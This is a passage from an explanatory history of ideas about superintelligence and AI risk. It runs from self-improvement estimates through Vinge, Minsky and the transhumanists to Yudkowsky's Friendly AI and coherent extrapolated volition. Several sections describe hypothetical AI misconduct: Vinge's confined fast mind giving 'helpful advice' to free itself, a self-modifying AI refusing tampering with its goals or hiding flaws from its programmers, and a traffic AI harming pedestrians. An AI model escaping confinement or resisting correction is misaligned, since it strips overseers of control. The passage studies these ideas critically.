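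In industries from agriculture to semiconductors the figure has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also find it too low when they leave out the help AI gives to research. That help adds a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

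direct effect of efficiency + (effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

To estimate this, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that the product of three terms must exceed 1. The first, the return to research, is 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The third, the effect of efficiency on capability, is about 6.5 when they measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. The second, the effect of capability on research effort, must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

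They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has added around 9% since coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) appeared, which is not enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But they find that the return has been rising, and they do not rule out reaching the threshold in the near future.

The result is sensitive to the first term. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast efficiency grows, from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale to 10-fold a year for the whole process. With the same formula, the lower figure raises the threshold to about 18%, and the higher figure lowers it to about 7%, which the present 9% already exceeds. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been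 growing faster than the model assumes, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold is higher.

The 9% figure is no more certain. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the developers of Claude Mythos Preview, a recent model, reported being about four times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the size of these gains hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear.

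Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose training an AI has two steps, each using half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency can then at most double, however much they improve that step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts" that stall until AI can also help with the harder step. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also stall progress. Phil Trammell, who co-wrote the paper, wrote a July 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites. According to the report's title, limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. If each experiment depends on the one before, a thousand AI researchers cannot finish the series a thousand times faster than one could.

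More capable AI, however, earns its developers more money, which they can spend on chips and data to make it even more capable. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening within AI firms, and it could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not.

An acceleration could also be narrower than the one Good imagined. His machine surpasses people at everything, but the loop needs only a machine that is good at improving AI. AI might improve quickly in the kinds of programming and mathematics where results are easy to check, while its usefulness in the rest of the economy grew much more slowly. How close AI developers are to even this narrower acceleration depends partly on how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on that spending.

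## How transhumanists took up the idea, 1983 to 2000

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In the 1980s he gave a new name, the Singularity, to the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Good had described. He meant the point after which smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable to us. Many who took up the idea were transhumanists, who mostly saw it as good news. They hoped to live for centuries and to make their own minds faster, and a superhuman intelligence looked like the quickest way to achieve both.

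### Vinge's Singularity

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Singularity Weblog reproduces the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*.

He gave the full argument ten years later at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it:

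1. Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users.
3. People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists improve the human brain.

The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on its steady progress. That trend can be used to estimate when computers will be powerful enough, but not when anyone will know how to program them. Vinge expected many false starts with the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

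No one knew how powerful the brain was, either. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers already had at least a thousandth of its power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, so computers might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the first gap would take up to 20 years and the second about 66. Vinge thought that if the gap was as large as ten billion, hardware progress might level off before anything "woke up", because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated chips.

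Good had expected machines to speed up progress by designing better machines. Vinge added a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each new design has to be tried out in the world. People can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. The comparison works best for problems that can be solved by thinking, since a simulation is limited by what its maker already knows about the world.

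Vinge acknowledged that von Neumann had used the word "singularity" before him. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled von Neumann saying that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a singularity. But Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge saw the superhuman mind as the essence of the idea.

Vinge also quoted Good's 1965 passage on the ultraintelligent machine, including the condition that the machine be docile, and complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or robins. The complaint is fair to the passage but not to Good. In texts Vinge did not cite, Good had written about human extermination (1959) and about a machine that imprisons its opponents (1970).

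### Confinement and rules

Vinge believed that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought people could still influence how the Singularity began, even through small actions, but he was not sure which actions would be right.

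The American engineer Eric Drexler was more hopeful about control. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised nanotechnology, which he used to mean machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected AI systems to speed up engineering enormously. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare people for such technologies. Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming and that it posed a threat. In Vinge's summary, he proposed to surround it with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine its results and use them safely.

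Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house and have only limited contact with your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you would surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, three years of your planning take about a minute and a half of the masters' time. Vinge was applying Wiener's argument about speed to a prisoner who is trying to escape.

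But the prisoner in Vinge's story is a human being, who naturally wants to leave. Vinge did not explain why a machine would want to, just as Good had not explained why his machine would resist being switched off. The masters could also protect themselves by refusing any advice they did not understand, but they would then lose most of the benefit of keeping the prisoner.

Vinge called a mind of this sort, human in quality but much faster, "weakly superhuman". He thought strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. People confining a strongly superhuman mind might not understand its plans even with plenty of time.

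Vinge had a different objection to Asimov's idea of building rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous models. The argument fails if good rules reduce ability only slightly, or if one developer is so far ahead that it would keep its lead despite the loss. Vinge did not discuss either case.

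Vinge still found Asimov's dream of a willing machine slave wonderful. With a thousand times its owner's abilities, it could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left for itself. Vinge's essay describes other hopeful outcomes, including immortality and a world of "benevolent gods". It also describes the possibility of human extinction, and one he thought might be worse, in which minds equal to ours survive only as components of larger ones. He compared this to the different ways people treat animals.

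Vinge had hoped that the second and third routes, through computer networks and closer links between people and computers, would be safer than building AI. He called this approach Intelligence Amplification and suggested, for example, letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. But he warned that amplifying individuals' minds might create a sinister elite, and that people had evolved over millions of years to be ready to compete to the death. He wrote that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign. Transhumanists who preferred AI could use this argument, although a machine without inherited aggression would not necessarily care about people.

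### Minsky on wishes

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had considered the danger from the user's point of view in an afterword to Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names*. The University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future* calls the novella a founding work of cyberpunk fiction. The afterword is dated 1 October 1984, but the copy titled *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* carries a note that the web version was "considerably revised", so the wording may be later.

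Minsky predicted in his *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984) that people would stop writing out each step of a program. They would express their intentions in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He saw serious risks in this because the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more likely they are to learn too late that it has misinterpreted their goals. He illustrated the danger with Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw". Wiener had used the last two for the same purpose, but Minsky did not mention him here.

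Minsky then questioned something Wiener had mostly taken for granted, that people have a definite purpose and need only state it properly. He thought people deceive themselves when they say they know what they want but cannot quite express it, because nobody has a pure self with unmixed wishes at the centre of the mind. Someone who wants both to be left alone and to be looked after cannot resolve that conflict by choosing better words.

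Minsky thought the greatest risk would come when people built programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. People would be tempted to build them partly to avoid working out their own desires. He suggested that a person offered three wishes by a genie might well use the first to ask what he wanted most. "The slightest accident of careless design" could lead such powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of ours.

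Minsky took his examples of this from fiction. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* protect people from themselves, and the computer HAL in Arthur C. Clarke's story decides that people cannot properly appreciate the mission they have given it. The Mailman in *True Names* has ambitions of its own. These stories illustrate what Minsky feared but are not evidence that it would happen, and he did not explain how a careless design would produce such goals.

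### The circles that carried the idea

The ideas spread through a few overlapping groups. Minsky, for instance, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*. The Foresight Institute, which focused mainly on nanotechnology, treated AI as a second technology that could do great good or great harm and that people should prepare for.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the replacement of people by machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent robots as humanity's descendants, who would inherit its culture and take it further than biological people could. People might join them by transferring their minds to computers. Vinge relied on the book for the trend in computer hardware, and most participants in the 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Like Butler, Moravec expected machines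 to succeed people, but he thought people should be pleased, as good parents would be. This comparison assumes that the machines will carry on what people value. Children often do so because they grow up among people and share their nature, but a machine would do so only if somebody built or taught it that way.

The Extropians took their name from "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, co-founded *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and a mailing list followed in 1991. Its readers wanted longer lives and greater intelligence, and many of them distrusted government. They counted AI among the technologies that would free people from their biological limits. After Vernor Vinge died in 2024, More wrote in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that he was partly upset with himself for not having pushed his friend to have his body frozen for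 later revival.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea on the list for two weeks in September, with Vinge among the participants. The cryptographer Hal Finney asked whether people could understand posthumans at all. Damien Sullivan thought they could, since a human brain can in principle work through any computation with a pencil and enough paper. Yudkowsky replied that carrying out the steps is different from understanding them, since someone could train a dog to push the symbols around. He gave the example of a process that no machine with fewer than 10^18 internal states could reproduce. A brain has only about 10^14 connections, so it could follow the process one piece at a time but never represent the whole.

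In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to give transhumanism a more academic base. Its founding declaration extended moral concern to artificial minds as well as people and animals, and called for research into the long-term consequences of the new technologies. Bostrom also took part in the debates about Vinge.

### Yudkowsky's case for haste

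Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he said the essay set out to convey "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". It also proposed an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

In a later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), Yudkowsky begins by asking what happens to the two-year doubling of computer speeds once AIs do the research. If each doubling then takes half as long as the last, the result is the most favourable case of Good's explosion, which assumes that only thinking time limits the work.

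In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky described how he came to the subject. As a boy he had wanted to explore the galaxy, build his own planet and walk through his favourite fictional worlds as an uploaded mind. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and read that the Singularity was "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

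At that time he was sure that "the Powers [superintelligences] will be ethical", and that he would therefore survive and become one. By September 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He still wanted the Singularity. He asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", and said it affected his dedication little whether the chances in question were 0% or 90%.

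This indifference to the odds followed from his view of morality, which Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, set out at greater length. In order, his reasoning was roughly this:

1. "Questions of morality are questions of truth."
2. A superintelligence will be better than people at finding the truth.
3. It will drop any arbitrary goals its makers gave it, because such goals have no deeper justification.
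4. So if anything is truly worth doing, it will find out what that is and do it.
5. If nothing is worth doing, it makes no difference what people choose now.
6. So people should create a superintelligence as soon as they can.

Yudkowsky thought the third step very likely. He gave an 85% chance that there was a level of intelligence beyond which logical goals were certain to win, at least in AIs that people could design. He reasoned that as a mind repeatedly rewrote itself, a goal with no support would be lost for good if it faded even once. He wrote that people who expected their future selves to go on enjoying chocolate were engaging in wishful thinking.

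But a mind that rewrites itself has to judge each change by some standard, and the standard it already has is its present goals. If a machine's goal is to make bottles, learning that bottles have no deeper justification gives it no reason to stop. Yudkowsky pointed out that intelligent people often replace the goals evolution gave them. People who use contraception, however, are following some of their evolved desires at the expense of others, rather than reasoning their way to a goal that no desire supports. The fifth step is also doubtful, because most people would still rather live than die even if no moral truth exists.

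Yudkowsky did not claim to know what a superintelligence would do to people. He reduced the question to whether such a mind would still need resources, whether it would value human beings, and whether it would upgrade them by force.

| Needs resources | Values people | Upgrades by force | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | – | They die |
| Yes | Yes | – | They become superintelligent or stay human, whichever is more efficient |
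| – | Yes | Yes | They become superintelligent |
| – | Yes | No | They live on in a simulated world until they "grow up" |
| No | No | – | It probably gives them all the computing capacity they want, or leaves them alone |

He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said they changed every month. The same essay lists sixteen reasons why the human world might survive a Singularity. The last is that a superintelligence might keep arbitrary goals, "perhaps even goals programmed into them by humans". He rated this very slightly plausible, and warned that it was "incredibly dangerous and must not be tried". Three years later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he tried to work out how to give an AI good goals that would last.

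### More's doubt

Max More accepted that people would build human-level AI but doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow at once. But Vinge said in 1995 that it was "only a small leap" from machines as smart as people to smarter ones, according to an extract from *Wired* that Elon University preserves. Yudkowsky called More's objection the best anyone had raised, and wrote much of *Singularity Analysis* to answer it.

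Yudkowsky described the growth of a seed AI, an AI built to improve its own design, using three quantities. Power is the computing hardware it has, efficiency is how well its code uses that hardware, and the two together determine its intelligence. A more intelligent AI can improve its own code, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent still. Growth sustains itself if each gain leads to another at least as large, and otherwise stalls. Good's argument lacked this condition, though Yudkowsky had no measurements to apply to it.

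More could point out that all human beings have roughly the same level of intelligence. If minds tend to get stuck at some level, it might be that one. Yudkowsky admitted that this made the objection sound "almost inevitable", but he replied that a process directed by genes wires the human brain, and even clever people have no access to it. The human level is therefore little evidence of where a mind that can rewrite itself would stop.

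Yudkowsky expected the main obstacle to come earlier, before an AI understood its own architecture. His example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that worked in areas from games to chip design but could not program new domains for itself. An AI that passed this point and reached human-level thinking would also have a computer's speed. To illustrate this, he imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov wondering where to put his queen and getting the results of a million moves in a fraction of a second. He allowed that a hardware shortage might hold an AI at the human level for up to ten years, and he wrote several times that Max More could be right.

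### The Singularitarians and the race with nanotechnology

People who worked to bring about the Singularity called themselves Singularitarians. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he kept revising, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that they aimed to create at least one smarter-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future". He wanted a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005.

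Yudkowsky had a practical reason to hurry as well as a philosophical one. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, through war, and wrote that nobody could count on having until 2020, so AI had to come first. He planned to let volunteers develop the core software openly and to attract businesses with AI tools that made programming cheaper. A nonprofit institute would raise money and pay the staff. He hoped politicians would not interfere, and proposed to oppose or evade regulation of AI development. The founding of the Singularity Institute in July 2000 made much of this plan obsolete.

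The plan defines failure as an event that permanently prevents the Singularity by destroying all intelligent life in the solar system. If an AI counts as intelligent life, an AI that killed every human would not meet this definition. Yudkowsky added that most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, and that billions of deaths from war would probably be at least a partial failure. But the plan's main safeguard against nanotechnology was an AI, and he had said he could not predict how it would treat people.

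### Joy's opposite conclusion

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He had read Drexler and Moravec and believed much of what they predicted, including machines as intelligent as people by about 2030. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology mainly because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-copying machine or microbe could spread out of control, and a small group might be able to make one without a large factory or rare materials.

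Joy also quoted a passage arguing that people might drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. He had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found it persuasive before he saw that Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written it. The argument is close to the one in Butler's *Erewhon*.

He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research, an approach he called relinquishment. In "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future", More replied for the Extropians that relinquishment could not work worldwide and that delay would lead to deaths that new technology could prevent. His first point is essentially Vinge's argument from competition.

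Joy's best precedent for giving up a dangerous technology was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally in 1969, before most countries agreed to a ban. That decision counts against Vinge's claim that bans only hand a technology to someone else. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme, and biological weapons offered governments much less profit than AI promised. Yudkowsky, who also feared that nanotechnology could kill everyone, saw the difficulty of stopping research as a reason to build AI first. Even if he was right that nobody could stop it, building AI first would make people safer only if the AI was less likely to kill them than the nanotechnological weapons it was meant to prevent.

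## How Friendly AI was meant to work

In 1998 Yudkowsky trusted that a superintelligence would find out what was right. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he called this view a huge philosophical blunder he had made at sixteen, and wrote that he did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty.

Yudkowsky then began a short supplement to a paper on programming a superhuman AI. Eight months later, the supplement was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper, he announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). The Singularity Institute launched it that June as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which defined Friendly AI by what it does. An AI that can make plans in the real world should benefit people and not harm them, whether or not it feels anything like human friendship.

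### Seed AI and the cost of a wrong goal

A seed AI is built to understand and improve its own design, and it can use the gains from each rewrite of its code to make the next one. Yudkowsky thought the most likely result was a single AI that quickly became superintelligent, developed nanotechnology and gained nearly absolute physical power over the world.

He argued that designers should plan for this case even if they thought it unlikely. A cautious accountant planning a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. Like the engineer, a cautious AI designer should assume that the AI will change drastically within weeks or hours, that nobody will be able to shut it down, and that its programmers have made basic philosophical mistakes.

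Self-modification makes the choice of goals urgent. An ordinary program keeps whatever restrictions its programmer wrote, but a seed AI can remove them. In Yudkowsky's view, a feature will last only if the AI would put it back after losing it. The AI judges such changes by its present goals, so it tends to keep those goals, whether they are good or bad. He later wrote that a self-modifying AI with a fixed goal "won't let anyone tamper" with it.

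Wiener had thought people could be safe either by keeping the ability to stop the machine or by getting its purpose right at the start. Yudkowsky's assumptions ruled out the first option, and he thought programmers would almost certainly get something wrong. He therefore wanted an AI that would help find and correct their mistakes.

This changed what the programmers had to supply. Yudkowsky used "content" for the right decisions in particular cases, "acquisition" for the ability to learn them, and "structure" for whatever makes the AI want to learn them. He thought only the problem of structure was unique to Friendly AI. Mistakes in content would be small risks if the AI could learn better and wanted to.

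### One supergoal and its subgoals

A supergoal is something an AI values for itself, and a subgoal is something it values only as a way to reach a supergoal. Someone who opens a car door in order to drive to work has no further use for the open door if the office turns out to be closed. In the goal system that Yudkowsky proposed, every subgoal gets its value in this way:

value of an action = (chance of the result with the action − chance without it) × value of the result − cost of the action

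His example is a simple AI alone in a room during a thunderstorm. It has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer screen, and its goal is a loud noise, worth 100 points. It has observed that flashes come before loud noises, and assigns an 80% probability to flashes causing them. If they do, a flash produces a noise 95% of the time.

The AI can make a flash with its screen, but doing so loses it 1 point. Allowing for a small chance of real lightning, it puts the chance of a noise at 76.19% if it flashes the screen and 0.95% if it does not. Flashing is worth 75.24 − 1 = 74.24 points, so the AI does it. No noise follows, and its confidence that flashes cause noises falls to about 17%. After a second failure it falls to about 1%, and another flash is no longer worth losing a point. An AI that came to value flashes merely because they had accompanied noises would have kept making them.

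A Friendly AI has Friendliness as its only supergoal and values other goals only because they serve it. It values improving itself, for example, because a more capable Friendly AI could do more for people. Yudkowsky stressed that an action that does not serve Friendliness has no value to the AI, so Friendliness does not have to overrule its other goals. Programmers who want the AI to spend most of its time on self-improvement should tell it why this will help people, rather than add self-improvement as a second supergoal.

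He used the example of an AI that controls a city's traffic to show the danger of leaving out this connection. If the AI treats congestion as bad in itself, it may start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It could do this without caring more about traffic than about people, because it has never learned that running people over is bad.

### The programmers' word as evidence

A young AI will not understand why many of its subgoals are useful, so its programmers have to tell it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat what they typed as evidence, much like a reading from a camera, and to weigh it by Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. He imagined an AI that gives only a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, it expects the following:

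| | Programmers say it does | Programmers say it does not | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity leads to discoveries | 9,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Curiosity does not | 9 | 72,000 | 17,991 |

If the programmers say that curiosity leads to discoveries, the AI must be in one of the 9,009 worlds in the first column. The programmers are right in 9,000 of these, so the AI's confidence in the claim rises from 10% to 99.9%.

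Most of this jump comes from assuming that programmers would praise a useless habit only once in 10,000 cases. If they did so once in 100 cases, the 9 would become 900 and the AI's confidence would reach only 91%. Yudkowsky said that he had made up the numbers, and he saw that the AI's trust in its programmers would depend partly on what they told it. His solution was that the AI can check their statements against what happens. If they call statements 99% certain and one in five turns out false, it will learn to read "99%" as 80%. He therefore told programmers never to exaggerate, even when they were frightened.

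Honest statements from the programmers can also make a subgoal persistent. Suppose they are 98% sure that curiosity pays off hugely, but only about once in a thousand tries. An AI that accepts their estimate would have to fail about 6,000 times in a row before its confidence in that claim fell to 10%.

Yudkowsky meant to treat the supergoal in a similar way. His April announcement listed "Bayesian programmer-affirmed supergoals" among the paper's topics, and the paper requires a Friendly AI to look for the true philosophy of Friendliness despite its programmers' mistakes. The AI's current idea of Friendliness is then a best guess that further evidence can change. But evidence about goals is harder to check than evidence about means. The AI can judge whether curiosity is useful by the discoveries it leads to, but no experiment shows that a goal is right, so the AI can only compare what the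 programmers have said with other signs of what they meant.

### A goal stated wrongly

The traffic controller example, with invented probabilities, shows how this would work. Its programmers tell it that Friendly traffic control means the shortest possible journeys, and forget to mention pedestrians. The AI assigns a 90% probability to the literal reading, that only journey times matter, and 10% to the reading that journey times matter because people want to arrive safely. It then calculates that journeys would be shortest if cars never stopped at crossings.

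The programmers had also told it that people do not want to be hurt, and this conflicts with the plan. The precautions in Yudkowsky's design lead to these steps:

1. The AI checks the plan's consequences widely before acting, because the plan is large and some of its effects are irreversible.
2. It obeys a standing rule against harming people, even though the plan looks good by the goal as stated.
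3. It describes the conflict to the programmers and asks what they meant.
4. It treats their answer as evidence and revises the goal.
5. It traces the mistake to its source, so that it will not make similar ones.

Suppose the programmers react with horror. The AI expects this reaction 1% of the time if the literal reading is right and 90% of the time if safety matters. The reaction therefore raises the probability that safety matters from 10% to (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01), or about 91%. Short journeys become a subgoal and have no value where they lead to deaths. If short journeys had been a fixed supergoal, the AI would have learned from this reaction only that the programmers might try to interfere.

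Yudkowsky called the standing rule in the second step an injunction. He compared such rules to the habit of leaving early for the airport. The extra half hour usually looks like a waste, but it protects a traveller against delays he has not thought of. A young AI is bad at predicting consequences, so it should keep to some rules even when it sees no reason for them.

The AI may also conclude that the programmers' correction is itself a mistake. Yudkowsky allowed it to record that it disagrees, that it is complying only because it is immature and unsure, and that it can correct the matter once it matures. He considered this normal thinking, not disobedience. But it means the programmers can correct the AI only while it considers itself immature, and after that people depend on its having learned well.

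The method has other limits. Bayes's theorem only moves probability among interpretations the AI has thought of, so if it had never thought of safety, the programmers' horror could not have raised that interpretation to 91%. Programmers also cannot correct an error they all share. Yudkowsky wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was, but it would need evidence from a source other than the programmers.

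He also worried about a mistake that would destroy the goal system after the AI had become clever enough to hide the mistake from the programmers, but before it could find the mistake itself. He expected many harmless crashes and obvious failures to come first, so programmers who had seen none could be fairly confident that no hidden failure had occurred. This assumes that obvious failures are much more common than hidden ones, and nobody had built a seed AI to test that.

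### Prohibitions and human motives

Asimov-style laws, such as a rule that no AI may ever kill a person, leave out the reasons for the prohibition. People use those reasons to judge hard cases. Yudkowsky asked, for example, whether a doctor is unfriendly if he gives a lethal injection to a dying patient who has asked for it. He still saw the instinctive appeal of such laws, since people fear that an AI will exploit any exception they allow.

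Yudkowsky's main objection to a list of prohibitions was that it treats the AI as a prisoner who wants to break them. If an AI has stopped wanting to be Friendly, he wrote, its makers have already lost. *What is Friendly AI?*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, compares piling up restraints on an AI that still wants to be Friendly to charging at a door you think is locked and finding it ajar. Yudkowsky did not reject safeguards altogether. He thought a Friendly AI would help to build them, since it too would want protection against a fault in its code.

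In 2004 he added that moral rules make sense to us only because people share hundreds of drives that the rules leave out. If human values had 245 components and programmers transferred only ten to an AI, it would disregard the other 235 and might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty.

Yudkowsky argued that people imagine AIs rebelling because they read human motives into machines. A man punched in the nose clenches his fists without thinking, because humans evolved an instinct to retaliate. A young AI might only note that a fist had hit its nose and decide not to stand there next time. To invent retaliation, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker wanted to harm it in particular, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back.

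He explained selfishness and resentment in the same way. People evolved in tribes where status helped decide who got food and mates, so they dislike being at the bottom. Candidates for chief who sincerely overestimated themselves won more support than those who admitted their limits or lied about them, so people also evolved to think too well of their own motives. Such instincts are complicated, and he saw no reason to expect them to appear in a program by accident.

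The argument removes one reason to expect hostility, but a machine can be dangerous without being hostile, like the traffic controller that runs people over. Yudkowsky said that films had taught people to worry about the wrong things, but he did not say there was nothing to worry about.

Yudkowsky's treatment of badly worded wishes seems less convincing at first. Wiener had used the monkey's paw to show what happens when a machine carries out a purpose literally. Yudkowsky answered that minds can interpret wishes sensibly, since a person who decides to cross the street does not pave it over or spend the rest of his life crossing it. But a person understands his own wish because he already has all the unspoken desires behind it. Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI those desires as well, so that it would come up with the wish itself. This is a much larger task than wording an order carefully,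 and in 2001 he had only a rough account of which desires the AI should have.

### What people would want

The paper assumed what Yudkowsky called volition-based Friendliness, under which the AI should prevent involuntary pain, death and alteration, and try to fulfil people's requests. In the most extreme case he considered, the AI would run all the matter in human space as an operating system runs a computer, and would make it physically impossible to harm people without their permission.

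A request can be mistaken. In 2004 Yudkowsky gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred wants in the fuller sense, and "extrapolation" for working it out from what Fred is like now.

His proposal of May 2004 was that the first Friendly AI should act on the coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, of humankind. It should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It should also allow for how they would have grown up together. The conditions do different jobs:

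- **Knowing more** corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's guess about the box.
- **Thinking faster** finds solutions that people would prefer if they had time to work them out.
- **Being more the people they wished they were** removes desires they reject. If Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred but wishes he did not hate anyone, killing the man is not part of his volition.
- **Growing up together** includes what people would learn from one another, because nobody forms values alone in a padded cell.

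The further the extrapolation goes, the less a person today may recognise the result. Yudkowsky called this "distance". He used "muddle" for contradictory wishes, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana, and "spread" for uncertainty about what a person would come to want.

Wishes are coherent when many people would clearly want the same thing and few would strongly oppose it. A strong, clear wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%, so this is not a majority vote. The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to impose it. Where people's futures depend on decisions they have not yet made, it should leave their options open. If it cannot find enough agreement to act at all, it should stop safely in a way everyone can see.

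Suppose humanity consists of Ana, Boris and Chen, who live beside a marsh where people catch fever.

| Question | What they say now | What they would want | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fever | Ana and Boris blame the marsh air and want to drain the marsh; Chen wants to keep it for the birds | All three want to stop the mosquitoes that spread the fever, and none needs to drain the marsh | Stops the mosquitoes |
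| Boris's home | Ana wants to drive Boris out | Ana wishes she did not hate Boris, and would then let him stay | Lets Boris stay |
| An old oak | Ana and Boris want to fell it; Chen wants to keep it | Ana and Boris have weak, muddled wishes; Chen has a strong, clear one | Protects the oak |
| The spare field | Ana wants rice, Boris wants barley and Chen wants trees | They still disagree | Leaves the choice to them |

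In the first two rows, the disagreement disappears once people know more or become more like the people they wish to be. In the third row it remains, and the strength of each wish matters. Yudkowsky gave no formula for this, but one could multiply the strength of each wish by its clarity and add the results, counting opposing wishes as negative. If Ana and Boris each want to fell the oak with strength 4 and clarity ½, and Chen wants to keep it with strength 8 and clarity 1, the total is 2 + 2 − 8 = −4, so the oak stays even though two of the three want to fell it.

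Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was only a starting point. Its main task was to find out what code humanity would want to run, and that code might replace it. On a mailing list in June 2004, Yudkowsky explained that the collective volition would also decide what the AI's own code should be, rather than being an outside authority that a separate AI would try to satisfy.

The new proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), addressed several weaknesses of the 2001 design. An AI that extrapolates volition does not have to carry out a mistaken request. It can look for errors that the programmers share, because it works out what all of humanity would want. The proposal also dropped the assumption that nobody may ever affect another person without consent, a rule Yudkowsky had once favoured and now doubted. But CEV specifies only what the AI should aim at, and the essay leaves open how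 to build a self-modifying AI that reliably keeps any aim. Without a way to do that, he wrote, its designers' intentions would make no difference.

### Whose volition counts?

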